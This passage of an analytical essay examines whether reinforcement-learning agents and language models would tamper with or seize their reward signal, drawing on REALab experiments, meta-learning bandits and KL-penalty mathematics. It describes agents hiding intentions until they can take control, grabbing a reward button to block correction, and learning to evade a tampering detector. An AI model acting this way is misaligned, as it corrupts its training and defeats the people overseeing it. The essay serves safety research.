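Turner also argues that a capable agent with some other goal would deliberately leave the reward button alone. If the robot wants trash put away and understands that pressing the button would make it want to press buttons, it can foresee that less trash would get put away, so it decides not to press. The same reasoning works for almost any goal. Turner thinks this is why most people with goals of their own avoid addictive drugs.

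The argument requires the agent to acquire its goal and its foresight before it first presses the button. If it presses the button while exploring early in training, the update will make it more likely to do so again. Turner proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. But this requires the designers to know when the agent can do this and to have found every way it could reach the button.

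Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the argument, thinks the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values in ways it did not endorse. He classes this as seeking power, which helps with almost any goal, rather than as seeking reward.

The remark matters because lasting control of the button is reward seizure whatever the motive. An agent that fits Turner's account and has no interest in reward could still seize the button. It would resemble the agent in Everitt and colleagues' grid that walked around the user to avoid a correction. It might later behave differently from a reward maximizer, since it would not need a stream of high rewards and could disconnect the button. How much it then took from other people would depend on its goal. A robot that wanted one room kept tidy might need little more than to be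 left alone, but a robot that wanted as little trash as possible in the world, for as long as possible, would have reasons of its own to acquire energy and resist interference.

Such an agent might also collect reward on purpose. One contributor to the debate imagines aliens training a person to maximize some score. The person doesn't care about the score but might maximize it to convince the aliens that the training can end. A policy that did the same would look like a reward optimizer throughout training and stop behaving like one afterwards.

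### What is optimal and what training finds

Bengio and colleagues argue that tampering is the best possible policy for an agent that maximizes long-term reward, if the agent is capable of tampering. They rely on the 2022 argument, and Cohen co-authored both papers, so this is a restatement rather than independent support. Their analogy is a bear cub trained to do tricks for fish. When the bear grows up and notices its own strength, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands instead of doing tricks.

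They assume that people watch an AI too closely during training for it to tamper. They write that it might still reinterpret its past rewards later. An agent that understood its own training could adopt a proximal model, in which success had only ever required a high number in a certain memory location. They regard this as the only correct way to generalize from its experience. Since people would switch off a machine they caught tampering, the agent would also have reason to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take control.

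This generalization is correct if the agent is trying to maximize reward in situations that training never covered. But past rewards fit the distal and proximal models equally well, so no update can distinguish them before the agent has tampered. Bengio and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize the rewards it anticipates, even if they never arrive. Turner denies this assumption for policy-gradient agents. The bear example does not settle the disagreement, because bears want fish before anyone trains them, and a network that has only had its weights adjusted need not have any comparable desire.

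The mathematics of the update shows how far apart the best policy and the trained policy can be. For a policy that keeps a score for each action in a single situation, the average change in the score of action b per update is

α · π(b) · (Q(b) − V)

where Q(b) is the return that b brings and V is the policy's average return. The pull toward an action is proportional to the probability that the action already has. If tampering has a probability of one in a billion and would bring a million more than usual, the product of the last two terms is 0.001. An ordinary action with a probability of 0.3 and an advantage of 0.05 gives 0.015, so the pull toward that slight improvement is fifteen times as strong as the pull toward the jackpot. Training estimates these averages from samples, so the pull toward tampering will usually be exactly zero.

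The horizon also matters, because a plan whose reward arrives after the recorded episode ends adds nothing to R, so no update can directly strengthen its early steps. Unless the episodes or the value estimates covered the long term, the policy would have to generalize from short plans to long ones.

Cohen's main reply is that it would take tremendous evidence to persuade him that an agent could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. This reply does not depend on which actions training samples. He grants an exception for narrow agents such as chess programs. His argument is stronger for the series of unfamiliar video games he uses to defend Assumption 1, because a policy that does well there must itself contain a learning algorithm. The strength of his reply depends on how much of the world's valuable work resembles these games, which remains an open question.

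Cohen also thinks that part of the disagreement is verbal. He says that a program believes reward comes from winning at chess, while a critic says that it just wants to win. If the program is convinced that reward comes from winning, Cohen says, "we're saying the same thing". He prefers his own wording because it emphasizes that such a program needs an enormous bias toward one explanation of its reward. On this view, Turner's agents are cases in which Assumption 3 of the 2022 argument fails.

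The two descriptions match for an agent that cannot change its mind, but differ for one that can. Suppose each program wins a game and receives no reward, then loses one and receives a large reward. A program that believed reward came from winning, but was not wholly certain, would have reason to revise its view and try losing again, while a program that just wanted to win would not, because the reward would not be evidence about what it wanted. In a policy trained by gradients, the training program could still make losing more likely by changing the weights. Cohen and Turner disagree about whether the policy itself would also conclude, while acting, that losing is worth trying again, and choosing one description over the other does not resolve that disagreement.

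### Tampering in REALab

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes DeepMind's test environment for tampering, which has no secure channel to keep the reward out of the agent's reach. REALab is a simulated room that the agent sees in the first person. The reward the agent receives is the distance, along one axis, between two blocks on the floor.

The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks like any other object. If it moves the offset block, it corrupts the reward for one step, because the simulator puts that block back in position when it writes the next value. If it moves the base block, every later reading is wrong too. The experimenters measure how well the agent did the task using the true reward, which the agent cannot influence. Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks to stand for any source of feedback that an agent can influence, including a person whose opinions an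 automated assistant might change.

Uesato and colleagues tested a range of agents there. In their main task, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 is in a locked room that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the reading on the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

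Some agents received ordinary rewards. Others received approval, a rating of each action that accounts for its long-term consequences, so these agents only had to maximize the next rating. Half of the approval agents used Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The other half used a policy gradient method based on PPO.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
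|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, reward from a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
| Q-learning, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning on decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent indicates how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The agent in the second row gave up almost the whole task to manipulate its reward, so in that room it behaved much as Turner's definition of a reward optimizer requires. But it used Q-learning, which chooses actions by their estimated reward, and the experiment did not include a policy-gradient agent that maximized long-term reward in the same way. The 78 per cent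 therefore does not measure the agents that Turner's argument covers.

The policy-gradient agent trained on ordinary approval is closer to them. It tampered three times as often as the secure agent but still did most of the task. Uesato and colleagues found that agents trained on approval tampered only if they came across the blocks while collecting apples. They threw a block, received a high reading and then went back to collecting apples. As expected of agents that maximize only the next rating, they did not go looking for chances to tamper.

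The detector, a neural network trained on labeled examples, worked well before the agent trained against it. When tested on a tampering agent it had not encountered, it caught every episode in which tampering occurred. The experimenters then subtracted a penalty from the reward when the detector indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode if the detector's confidence exceeded 50 per cent. Training reinforced tampering that the detector missed, and the agent eventually learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the cutoff in 46 per cent of episodes.

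These results show that reinforcement strengthens tampering when an agent can stumble on it. A block on the floor is easy to bump into, so the experiments avoid the problem of the one-in-a-billion action. They do not test the prediction that an agent that has never tampered will work out that it should. Each figure is an average over two training runs, and the tampering rate of the standard Q-learning agents varied by 20 percentage points across three runs.

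### Decoupled approval

The last row of the table shows a remedy that takes advantage of how policy gradients work. In every situation, the agent samples two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks for approval of the other, k. The update is

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇log π(k|s)

where d is the approval that the agent reads off the blocks. The action that can corrupt the reading is therefore never the one that the reading reinforces, unless the two samples happen to coincide.

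Suppose, leaving genuine approval aside, that the policy throws a block with probability 0.1 and that throwing adds 100 to the reading. In ordinary training, throwing returns 100 and the average return is 10, so the expected update toward throwing is 0.1 × (100 − 10) = 9, before multiplying by α. In decoupled training, a throw adds 100 to the rating of whichever action the agent asked about. This raises every action's rating by 10 on average, so the corruption favors no action and the expected update toward throwing is zero. A constant multiplied by ∇log π averages to zero, which is why the corruption cancels and also why PPO can subtract a prediction without introducing bias.

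Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is then the same as it would have been without corruption. The approver does not have to recognize tampering, and in the experiments it did not try to. This is a considerable advantage over the detector, which the agent could fool. The policy-gradient version tampered no more often than the secure agent, and its return of 13.7 was close to the secure agent's 14.8.

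The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to the rating of every possible query. If an assistant flatters its user into rating everything higher by the same amount, the shift cancels. If the assistant instead persuades the user that flattery is good, only the ratings for flattery go up, and training will reinforce flattery. An agent that overwrites every rating with the same number gains nothing and also stops learning, because the ratings no longer contain any information.

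The method also needs an approver that can judge the long-term consequences of a single action. In the experiments, the approver was a network that had already learned the task with access to the true reward. People would be slower and less accurate, and they might not be able to give reliable approval for work they don't understand well.

Bengio and colleagues cite 2024 experiments as later evidence of tampering, in which language models showed weak forms of it in scenarios researchers had built for the purpose. A language model may have read about rewards, tests and the programs that compute them before its reinforcement learning begins, whereas the agents in REALab had to discover by trial and error that moving a block changed their reward.

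## Trained policies that learn what is rewarded while they act

A policy trained by policy gradients does not need to receive its reward, but designers can add past rewards to its inputs. If the policy also has a memory, training can turn it into a second learning system that works out what is rewarded while it acts, even after its weights stop changing. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning. Gwern considers it a flaw in Turner's argument, even for the methods Turner restricts it to, because a training method that models nothing may produce a policy that pursues reward.

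### Two arms that swap

Gwern's example is a two-armed bandit, a machine with two arms, only one of which gives reward. Suppose REINFORCE trains a network that has no inputs and only chooses an arm. If the left arm gives reward, the network learns to choose left. If someone then freezes the weights and moves the reward to the right arm, the network keeps choosing left out of a habit that reward reinforced, as Turner would predict.

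Further training corrects the habit slowly. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the bad arm 10 per cent, and the network chooses left 99.9 per cent of the time when the swap happens. Under the average policy-gradient update with a step size of 0.1, the network takes about 6,300 pulls to reach the point of choosing each arm equally often, because it so rarely pulls the right arm.

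A recurrent network, by contrast, carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. In this version, it also receives its past choices and rewards. Training it with the same method on a machine whose arms occasionally swap payoffs produces a network that, after a swap, pulls the old arm a few times, gets nothing, and changes to the other arm. Its weights stay the same throughout, and only its hidden state changes as evidence accumulates.

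The best possible policy for this machine follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the odds that a swap has just happened are 1 to 99, and ignore any further swaps. A failure on the old arm has a probability of 0.9 if the arms have swapped and 0.1 if they have not, so each failure multiplies the odds by 9:

| Failures in a row | Odds of a swap | Probability of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
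| 1 | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 3 | 729 to 99 | 88% |

If q is the probability of a swap, the old arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 − 0.8q and the other arm with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. Changing arms is better once q exceeds one half, which happens at the third failure. A success on the old arm divides the odds of a swap by 9, which cancels one failure. If the agent changes arms and immediately fails, the odds fall back to 81 to 99 and it should return to the old arm.

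A simple tally gives the same behavior. The agent adds one for each result that favors a swap, subtracts one for each result that counts against it, and uses the new arm whenever the tally is at least 3. Gwern notes that a short rule like this could replace the recurrent network. The switch therefore doesn't show whether the network contains anything like a model of the machine. It does show that reward can affect the policy's choices directly, as evidence, which it could not do in the network without inputs.

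The example can't show whether the recurrent network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the only task on this machine is to get reward.

### Networks that learned to learn

Two groups trained recurrent networks of this kind in 2016. One was Duan, Schulman and colleagues, who in *RL²* gave a network its previous action and reward at every step and kept its hidden state throughout its time on one problem. They used TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO, to maximize the total reward over that time. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that this objective makes quick exploration worthwhile, because what the network learns early increases its later rewards.

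Duan and colleagues tested their network on new bandits with up to 50 arms, each with a random chance of paying. They compared it with methods that people had designed for such problems, including the Gittins index, a near-optimal calculation, and Thompson sampling, which picks arms according to how likely each is to be best. These are the average total rewards over 1,000 bandits:

| Bandit | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained network |
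|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network did worse than the Gittins index on the longest and largest problem. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the index, it did as well as the index, so the network could have played better but reinforcement learning had failed to find how. This is somewhat reassuring about long horizons, although better training methods could change that.

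Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, ran the most useful control. They trained a small recurrent network on 20,000 two-armed bandits of 100 pulls each, froze its weights and tested it on 300 new ones. It did better than Thompson sampling, though not as well as the Gittins index. When they removed only the reward from the network's inputs, performance fell to chance. Training still used reward to adjust the weights, but without reward as an input, the policy had no information about which arm was good. The good results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so they don't show how well such training usually works.

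The learned procedure can also resemble planning. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a 2018 experiment by Wang and co-authors in which policy gradients trained a recurrent agent on a two-step choice task. Neuroscientists use this task to tell model-based from model-free learners, and the agent behaved like a model-based one. It also learned faster when its environment changed more often. The same adjustment is right for the swapping arms. If swaps were ten times as common, with odds of 1 to 9, two failures would be enough to justify changing arms.

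DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, works on a much larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Each task has its own rules about what happens when certain objects come together, and the agent often has to discover them. In training, it got one to six attempts at a task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The simulator reset the world between attempts but did not clear the agent's memory.

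On over 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks, AdA improved when it had more attempts, even with its weights fixed. It tried combinations of objects, found one that worked and then carried out the solution more efficiently. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its scores rose about as quickly over successive attempts as human players' scores did, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores.

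AdA's training algorithm, which the paper calls model-based, learns to predict rewards up to four steps ahead, so AdA is weaker evidence than the bandit networks about what purely model-free training can produce. AdA also receives an encoded description of the goal along with its past rewards, so it mostly has to learn how to reach the goal, while the bandit networks have to learn which actions are rewarded.

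### Scores in a language model's prompt

A language model can receive past rewards as text. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had models attempt the same problem repeatedly with their weights fixed. Each new prompt contained the earlier answers, each with a number labeled "Reward", and an instruction either to try something different or to build on the best answers so far.

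One test was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. After 50 attempts per problem, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had solved 90 per cent of 100 problems at least once, compared with 49 per cent when it made repeated attempts without feedback. GPT-4.1 produced the rewards itself by judging how likely each step was to lead to 24. Results were worse when the prompts contained no rewards. In another test, a model wrote abstracts for papers published after its training data ended. Its score for overlap with the real abstracts kept rising over 200 attempts, while repeated sampling soon stopped helping. The model could not have known the real abstracts beforehand, so the rewards must have carried useful information.

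Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by falsifying the rewards. If a model learns from reward, reversing the rewards so that bad attempts look good should ruin its performance. But on programming problems and simulated science experiments, a nine-billion-parameter model still did much better when it saw earlier attempts with reversed rewards than when it saw no earlier attempts. Showing the attempts with random rewards, or without rewards, worked about as well as showing them with true ones.

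Kwon and colleagues then gave six models fixed sets of earlier attempts at programming problems and changed only the rewards. In 213 of 360 combinations of model and problem, the attempts did not help even with true rewards. In 133 they helped, but random or reversed rewards did at least as well. True rewards did better than both in only 14. The test was strict, because it counted ties as insensitivity to reward.

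A high reward made the models slightly more likely to repeat an attempt, and a low reward made them slightly less likely to. But this effect was at most about 14 per cent as large as the effect of showing the attempt at all. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the rate at which the models repeated it from 3 to 13 per cent, a far larger change than any change in reward produced.

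These findings are hard to fully reconcile with those of Song and colleagues, who removed rewards but did not reverse them. Model size may explain part of the difference, since Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-range models, none known to exceed 100 billion parameters. The tasks also matter, because a programming problem already states what the code should do, so a model can improve by reworking earlier attempts without using their scores. Wang and colleagues' network could improve only by using the scores, and its training rewarded it for doing so. A language model trained on many series of scored attempts, with no other sign of what was wanted, would resemble that network more closely than the language models in either study do.

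### Cohen's unfamiliar games

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen responds to Turner's claim that a trained policy need not care about reward by describing an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. The agent can't know in advance what counts as success in a new game. If it does well across many such games, it must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing. Cohen counts that observation as reward for his argument, whatever the programmers call it.

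An agent with suitable actions could interfere with that observation. Cohen gives the example of an agent that plays a Mario game and has learned to watch the score at the bottom of the screen. He expects such an agent, if capable, to tamper with its view of the score to find out whether its goal is the score itself or the events that normally raise it. Similarly, a chatbot might treat a user's "perfect, that's great" as evidence of success and then consider controlling what its microphone picks up.

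The experiments support the first half of this argument well. Wang and colleagues' network performed at chance without the reward input, so a policy that succeeds at such problems has to use reward as evidence. This is an important exception to the idea that reward shapes a policy but the policy never takes reward into account. The second half holds only if the agent considers the score display as a possible goal, and success at unfamiliar games does not by itself require that.

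### From pursuing a score to controlling it

Wang and colleagues stress that the learning procedure inside the network fits the tasks the network trained on. The network with two swapping arms needs only two hypotheses, that the left arm is good or that the right arm is. It has no hypothesis about the wire that carries the reward, so it fails Assumption 1 as badly as a chess program does. Cohen would reply that a more advanced agent would consider more hypotheses. Training on very varied games might produce such an agent, but if the display always matched the real points, it could also produce a policy that explores boldly within games and never considers the display itself.

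A policy could nevertheless learn to tamper without considering the screen at all. Suppose a network has trained on arms whose chances of paying are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and already knows one that pays 90 per cent of the time. It now finds a lever that simply writes a 1 into its reward input. For the network, this lever is another arm. After n rewards in a row, the best estimate of the lever's chance of paying is

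(n + 1) / (n + 2)

which passes 0.9 at the ninth pull. A network that had learned to estimate chances well would then prefer the lever, with no change to its weights. This weakens the reassurance that comes from tampering being too rare in training to be reinforced. The policy still has to try the lever, but it can learn to repeat the tampering by itself, and its training has taught it to try unfamiliar levers.

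Pulling the lever repeatedly is reward tampering but not reward seizure. To defend the lever, the policy would have to predict that someone might remove it, and then give up some reward now to prevent that. The training described above gave policies no practice at this. Wang and colleagues' bandits lasted 100 pulls, and AdA's longest training episodes lasted four minutes, after which its memory was cleared.

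None of these experiments tested whether an agent that pursues a score will also try to control its source. The bandit programs and AdA's simulator computed reward where the agent could not reach it. The REALab agents could reach the reward, but the researchers trained and tested them in the same kind of room, so training could have reinforced the tampering directly.

For a better test, experimenters could train a recurrent policy on many games whose score displays it cannot alter, freeze its weights, and then give it a new game in which one object changes the display without changing the real points. They could count how often the policy abandons the game to use that object. To test for seizure, which this count would not measure, they could then add a character that repairs the display and measure how much reward the policy gives up to stop the repairs.

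### When the goal comes in words

An instruction can replace some of this learning. Gwern points out that if the recurrent network also received an input identifying the good arm, it would learn in training to use that input, and could then change arms after a swap without failing first. But it would follow the input only because doing so had brought reward in training.

Suppose the input was right 99 per cent of the time in training. The odds that it names the wrong arm are then 1 to 99, the same as the odds of a swap in the earlier example. Each failure on the named arm multiplies those odds by 9, so after three failures the best policy disregards the instruction and pulls the other arm. If the input was always right in training, nothing in training teaches the policy when to override it, and the policy may follow it whatever the rewards. An instruction can therefore provide the strong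 prior bias that would make Assumption 3 fail, but only if training never rewards the policy for departing from the instruction. A flawed scoring program rewards such departures when it gives credit for something outside the instruction.

The words also have to be specific enough to settle what counts as success. AdA's goals are, because they are exact conditions on the positions of objects. The instruction "Write a report that my manager will like" leaves most of the goal open, and an assistant can learn the rest only by asking questions or watching how people respond. Those responses are then its evidence about the goal, and Cohen's argument applies to them as it does to the score on the screen.

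## Pretrained language models and what they learn about reward

Song and colleagues' models could use a number labeled "Reward" the first time one appeared in a prompt, presumably because they had learned about rewards from ordinary text. A language model has learned far more before reinforcement learning begins than a game-playing agent or a simulated robot has. Its training text covers software tests, exam graders, cheating, and often the methods developers use to train language models. This prior learning makes some parts of the reward-seizure argument more plausible and others less so.

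### From text prediction to reward

A language model's training usually has three stages. In the first, pretraining, developers adjust a large network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. This stage involves no reward. It produces a base model, which continues a text roughly as its author might have. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

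The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the model on the same kind of prediction, using a smaller set of examples in which an assistant responds well to requests. The model becomes much more likely to answer a question than to extend the list.

Reinforcement learning is the third stage. The network is now a policy whose situation is the text so far and whose actions are tokens. It writes an answer, the answer receives a score, and a policy-gradient method such as PPO uses the score to make the sampled tokens more or less likely. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists four sources for the score: direct human judgment, a learned reward model, another language model acting as a judge, and an automatic check. Automatic checks suit tasks such as mathematics problems with known answers. The score can apply to the whole answer or to separate steps within it.

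*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes the usual way to train a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of texts, developers train a reward model to predict which text a person would prefer, and they then train the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a learned reward predictor, like Dreamer's. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that developers typically build it from a pretrained language model too.

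The score reflects what users care about only indirectly. A reward model predicts the choices of the particular group of raters whose comparisons it was trained on, and those raters often disagree about what is good. In two well-known projects that Korbak and colleagues cite, the people who compared texts agreed with one another only 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on a fixed set of compared answers. One participant in the online debate about Turner's argument considers this closer to supervised learning than to reinforcement learning, since each comparison supplies only about one bit of human judgment. Another replies that the important difference is between learning from fixed data and learning from the model's own new attempts, and attributes to the second most of the known cases in which agents exploited a flawed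 reward. This distinction is useful because training on a fixed set of answers can't directly reinforce a form of tampering that none of them contains, while a model that keeps producing new attempts may eventually produce one that tampers.

### Five candidate sources of reward in a coding task

Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of dates. In training, the model writes the program on an isolated computer, a set of tests runs it, a grading program turns the test results into a number, and the computer stores the number for the training program to use. The model's reward could depend on any of the following, from the most distal to the most proximal:

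1. The user is helped.
2. The program works.
3. The tests pass.
4. The grader approves.
5. The stored score is high.

A program can work but still not help if the user needed the dates in a different format. It can also pass the tests but fail on dates that the tests omit. A grader that only searches the output for "all tests passed" may approve a program that does nothing but print those words. If the model can write to the file that stores the score, it can also raise the score without the grader's approval. Bengio and colleagues point out that the last step is a stored number whether the feedback comes from a person or a program.

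When every link works, all five explanations predict the same reward, just as the distal and proximal models did while the camera had a clear view of the box. But tests are often wrong, so ordinary training can provide evidence to distinguish between the explanations, whereas the camera example required an experiment.

Imagine a Bayesian agent that can see which programs work, which tests pass and which rewards follow. It considers two hypotheses: that reward follows passing tests without exception, and that reward follows working programs with a 2 per cent rate of random error. In 100 tasks, the tests give the wrong verdict twice. The first hypothesis predicts every reward exactly. The second assigns the same rewards a probability of

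0.98^98 × 0.02² ≈ 0.000055

If the agent started with equal odds, it would now favor the tests by about 18,000 to 1, without having tampered with anything.

If the grader always reported the test results correctly and the file always stored what the grader reported, the last three explanations still fit the data equally well. Flawed tests therefore push an agent of this kind one step along the chain, and it would need other failures or an experiment to go further. A language model trained by policy gradients doesn't perform this calculation, but the updates push it in a similar direction because they strengthen whatever produced passing tests, even when the program was wrong.

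### How pretraining makes proximal hypotheses cheap

The proximal model is very complex for a chess program because it requires concepts for computers, programs and memory registers. A language model already has those concepts. It needs only a few more words to represent the hypothesis that "the reward is whatever the grader returns", so an agent that favors simple hypotheses would have little reason to dismiss this one.

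Pretraining also enables a model to produce thoughts about reward, which later training can reinforce. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a sentence in that reasoning, such as "the tests only cover three dates", consists of sampled tokens, just as the answer does. If reward follows, the update makes both the sentence and the behavior it led to more likely.

In a 2025 note on his original argument, Turner wrote that he had not understood in 2022 that pretraining would allow such thoughts early in reinforcement learning. He added that training on human feedback may well reinforce them, but that the question still has to be settled by evidence.

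The concession matters because Turner had always accepted that an agent that already acted on thoughts about reward could become a reward optimizer. Nobody can now assume that a pretrained model lacks such thoughts, but it remains uncertain whether they affect what the model does and whether acting on them earns more reward than ordinary work.

In the average policy-gradient update, the pull toward a behavior is proportional to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the model reasons about the grader in 1 per cent of its attempts, and those attempts succeed ten percentage points more often than average. The pull is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001, the same as the pull toward the one-in-a-billion jackpot described earlier. But training would almost never sample the jackpot, while it would sample reasoning about the grader about ten times in every thousand attempts.

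### Habits that training can reinforce instead

Pretraining text describes graders and loopholes, but it also contains a vast number of examples of people doing their work properly. It includes programmers' explanations of fixes on forums, teachers' corrections of mistakes, and manuals on how things should work. Instruction tuning then trains the model mainly on the helpful part of this behavior. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model's most likely output is often an honest attempt at the task, and on many tasks an honest attempt earns the reward.

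If careful, honest work makes up half of the attempts and succeeds five percentage points more often than average, its pull is 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, which is 25 times the pull toward reasoning about the grader. Later in training, this can change. Once the model does careful work almost every time, the average success rate is about that of careful work, which then has almost no advantage. Reasoning about the grader may still help on tasks with flawed tests.

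Pretraining also makes the distal model easy to represent. A language model has already learned from text what helping someone with a request usually means, so unlike AIXI, it doesn't need a formal description of human satisfaction.

Bengio and colleagues still expect the agent to favor the proximal explanation, because one rule about a memory location accounts for success at many different kinds of request. This is a good argument against a collection of separate goals, such as one for dates and another for poems. It is weaker against "the user got what they asked for", which is also a single rule and which pretraining has made almost as short. Pretraining therefore reduces the chance of the overwhelming simplicity bias at issue in Assumption 3, whichever explanation it would favor.

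Some experiments show that pretraining text can affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Extra synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training stages weakened these effects but did not remove them. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, examines reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Training on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude does this, without demonstrating it, could make the behavior more or less common.

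Both results suggest that a developer can influence which habits the model brings to reinforcement learning. They also mean that training a model on writing about AI systems that seize their reward, including the literature on this argument, might make the behavior slightly more likely.

### Does human text teach planning for reward?

Gwern goes further and argues that Turner's argument is irrelevant to language models because it is restricted to model-free policy gradients. People predict the consequences of their actions and plan toward goals, and human text records them doing so in many different settings. He thinks a model pretrained to imitate this text therefore learns to act like a model-based planner, whatever algorithm later adjusts its weights. Gwern expects such a model to optimize its reward if it is intelligent and knowledgeable enough.

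Another participant in the exchange replied that he is also human and would not leave his family to spend the rest of his life in a machine that gave him pleasant experiences. He added that he does think people optimize reward in some sense, but only with many qualifications.

Gwern's argument supports one half of Assumption 2 well, since imitating people who plan requires some ability to plan. It gives less support to the other half, that the plans aim at reward. The people in the training text pursue money, friendship, revenge, good grades and correct answers, and almost none pursue a number on a training computer. Some of the text describes students who learn only what will be on the exam, and a model could extend that pattern to its own grader, but other text describes students who want to understand the subject. A model can learn both patterns by imitation, and which one training reinforces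 depends on what the scores reward.

### The penalty for leaving the pretrained model

Developers often add a penalty that discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reference is usually the model that instruction tuning produced. If π(y) is the new policy's probability of giving answer y and π₀(y) is the reference model's, the policy trains to maximize

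average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and β sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset each nat.

At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) to have the same value for every answer, where r(y) is the answer's reward. Rearranging gives

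π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states the same optimum for rewards based on human preferences and for automatic checks. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Consider a coding task so hard that the model's honest attempts fail the tests and get a reward of 0. The reference model makes an honest attempt with a probability of 0.5. With a probability of one in a million, it tampers with the tests and gets a reward of 1. All its other answers also get 0. At the best policy, the probability of tampering divided by that of honest work is

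(0.000001 / 0.5) · exp(1/β)

| β | exp(1/β) | Tampering relative to honest work | Share of all answers that tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.0003 | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.04 | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 970 | 99.8% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the model from tampering occasionally to tampering almost always. Tampering and not tampering are equally likely at a β of about 0.076. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a penalty that seems strong at one reward scale can be far too weak at another.

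The result also depends on the reward gap between tampering and honest work. If honest work also passes the tests, both get a reward of 1, the exponential factors cancel, and tampering remains two millionths as likely as honest work. Under pass-or-fail rewards, the pressure to tamper therefore comes from tasks that the model can't complete honestly, including those that are impossible because a test is wrong. Developers could reduce this pressure by removing such tasks or by giving the model some reward for saying it could not finish.

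The ratio depends just as much on the original probability of tampering. If the reference model tampered only once in a billion answers, the ratio at β = 0.05 would be 0.97 instead of 970. Training text that made tampering ten times as likely in the reference model would make the ratio ten times as high at every β. Habits from pretraining therefore affect the outcome throughout reinforcement learning, as long as the penalty is there. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if β is 0, the objective does not depend on the pretrained model. Pretraining then affects only where the search starts and which answers the model tries.

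The formula describes the best policy, which real training may never reach. Training can't list and reweight every possible answer, so it works from samples. As with any policy gradient, reward can't directly reinforce an answer that is never sampled. A low β removes a restraint on tampering but doesn't guarantee that the model will discover how to tamper.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. Because this inference is about which answers to give rather than where reward comes from, it doesn't make the model resemble AIXI. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about fine-tuned language models, because maximizing reward without the penalty makes a model repeat a few high-scoring texts, and because related methods that only match a target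 distribution work well.

If they are right, a fine-tuned model may never compare plans by their expected reward, and Assumption 2 fails. But the formula does not depend on how an answer earned its reward. If β is low enough, the best policy tampers almost every time, even if it is only a reweighted collection of human-like texts and contains no planner.

### Why the penalty may fail

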